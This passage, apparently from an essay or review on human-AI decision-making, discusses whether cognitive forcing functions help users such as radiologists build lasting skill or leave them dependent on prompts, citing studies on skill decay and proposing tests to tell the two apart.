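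Evidence from years of ordinary work is much scarcer. Buçinca and colleagues cite Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study of accountants whose firm stopped using a system for managing fixed assets. How far the accountants' skills had declined became apparent only after the system was gone. The study concerned older automation, but it shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden while the tool is still in use.

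None of these delayed tests compared a forcing function with ordinary AI advice on the same decisions, so it is unknown whether the radiologist would be a better reader after two years of giving her own answer first than after two years of seeing the AI's suggestion immediately.

### Knowing the task and knowing when to doubt the AI

A user who reads mammograms with AI software can learn more about mammograms, which will still be useful with another product or without AI. She can also learn where the software tends to fail, but that knowledge may be out of date after the next update.

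Learning to do the task and learning to catch the AI's mistakes need different tests. In the exercise experiment, contrastive explanations improved people's own choices, but the people who saw them followed as much wrong advice during the session as everyone else. The final tasks had no AI, so the experiment cannot show whether their new knowledge would have helped them catch its mistakes later.

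| Later test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| New cases without AI | Skill at the task |
| New cases with right and wrong advice, and no prompts | Whether she can tell when to doubt the AI unprompted |
| The same kind of cases, with prompts | How much she still depends on the prompts |

Researchers could give all three tests straight after training and again some weeks later, with a different set of cases each time.

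### Reflecting only when prompted

One objection to forcing functions is that they may teach people to rely on the interface to prompt them to think. People could then lose their good habits when the prompts are removed, or end up less careful than if they had never had prompts.

In the antibiotic trial, which involved no AI advice, most of the benefit of prompting clinicians for written reasons disappeared after the prompts ended. But a year later, these clinicians still had a slightly lower rate of inappropriate prescribing than clinicians who had never seen a prompt, so there was no sign that the prompts had made them worse.

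AI tools could do worse. A radiologist who has learned to take a missing prompt as approval may carry that habit to a tool that never prompts. Prompts can also leave users too little to work out for themselves. In the first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, some students who had to find planted errors complained that the hints turned into "straight-up corrections", so they had no need to think. Depending on help with the answer is different from depending on a reminder to reflect, but a tool that offers both could make users dependent on both.

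Designers could phase the prompts out, then keep measuring how often radiologists reject wrong advice and accept right advice, and compare them with a group that never had prompts. If the radiologists who had used prompts still judged the advice better, they would have learned something that lasts. If the two groups did equally well, the hospital would need to keep the prompts for as long as it used the software. If the radiologists who had used prompts did worse, the prompts would have left them more dependent on the software than advice without prompts would have.
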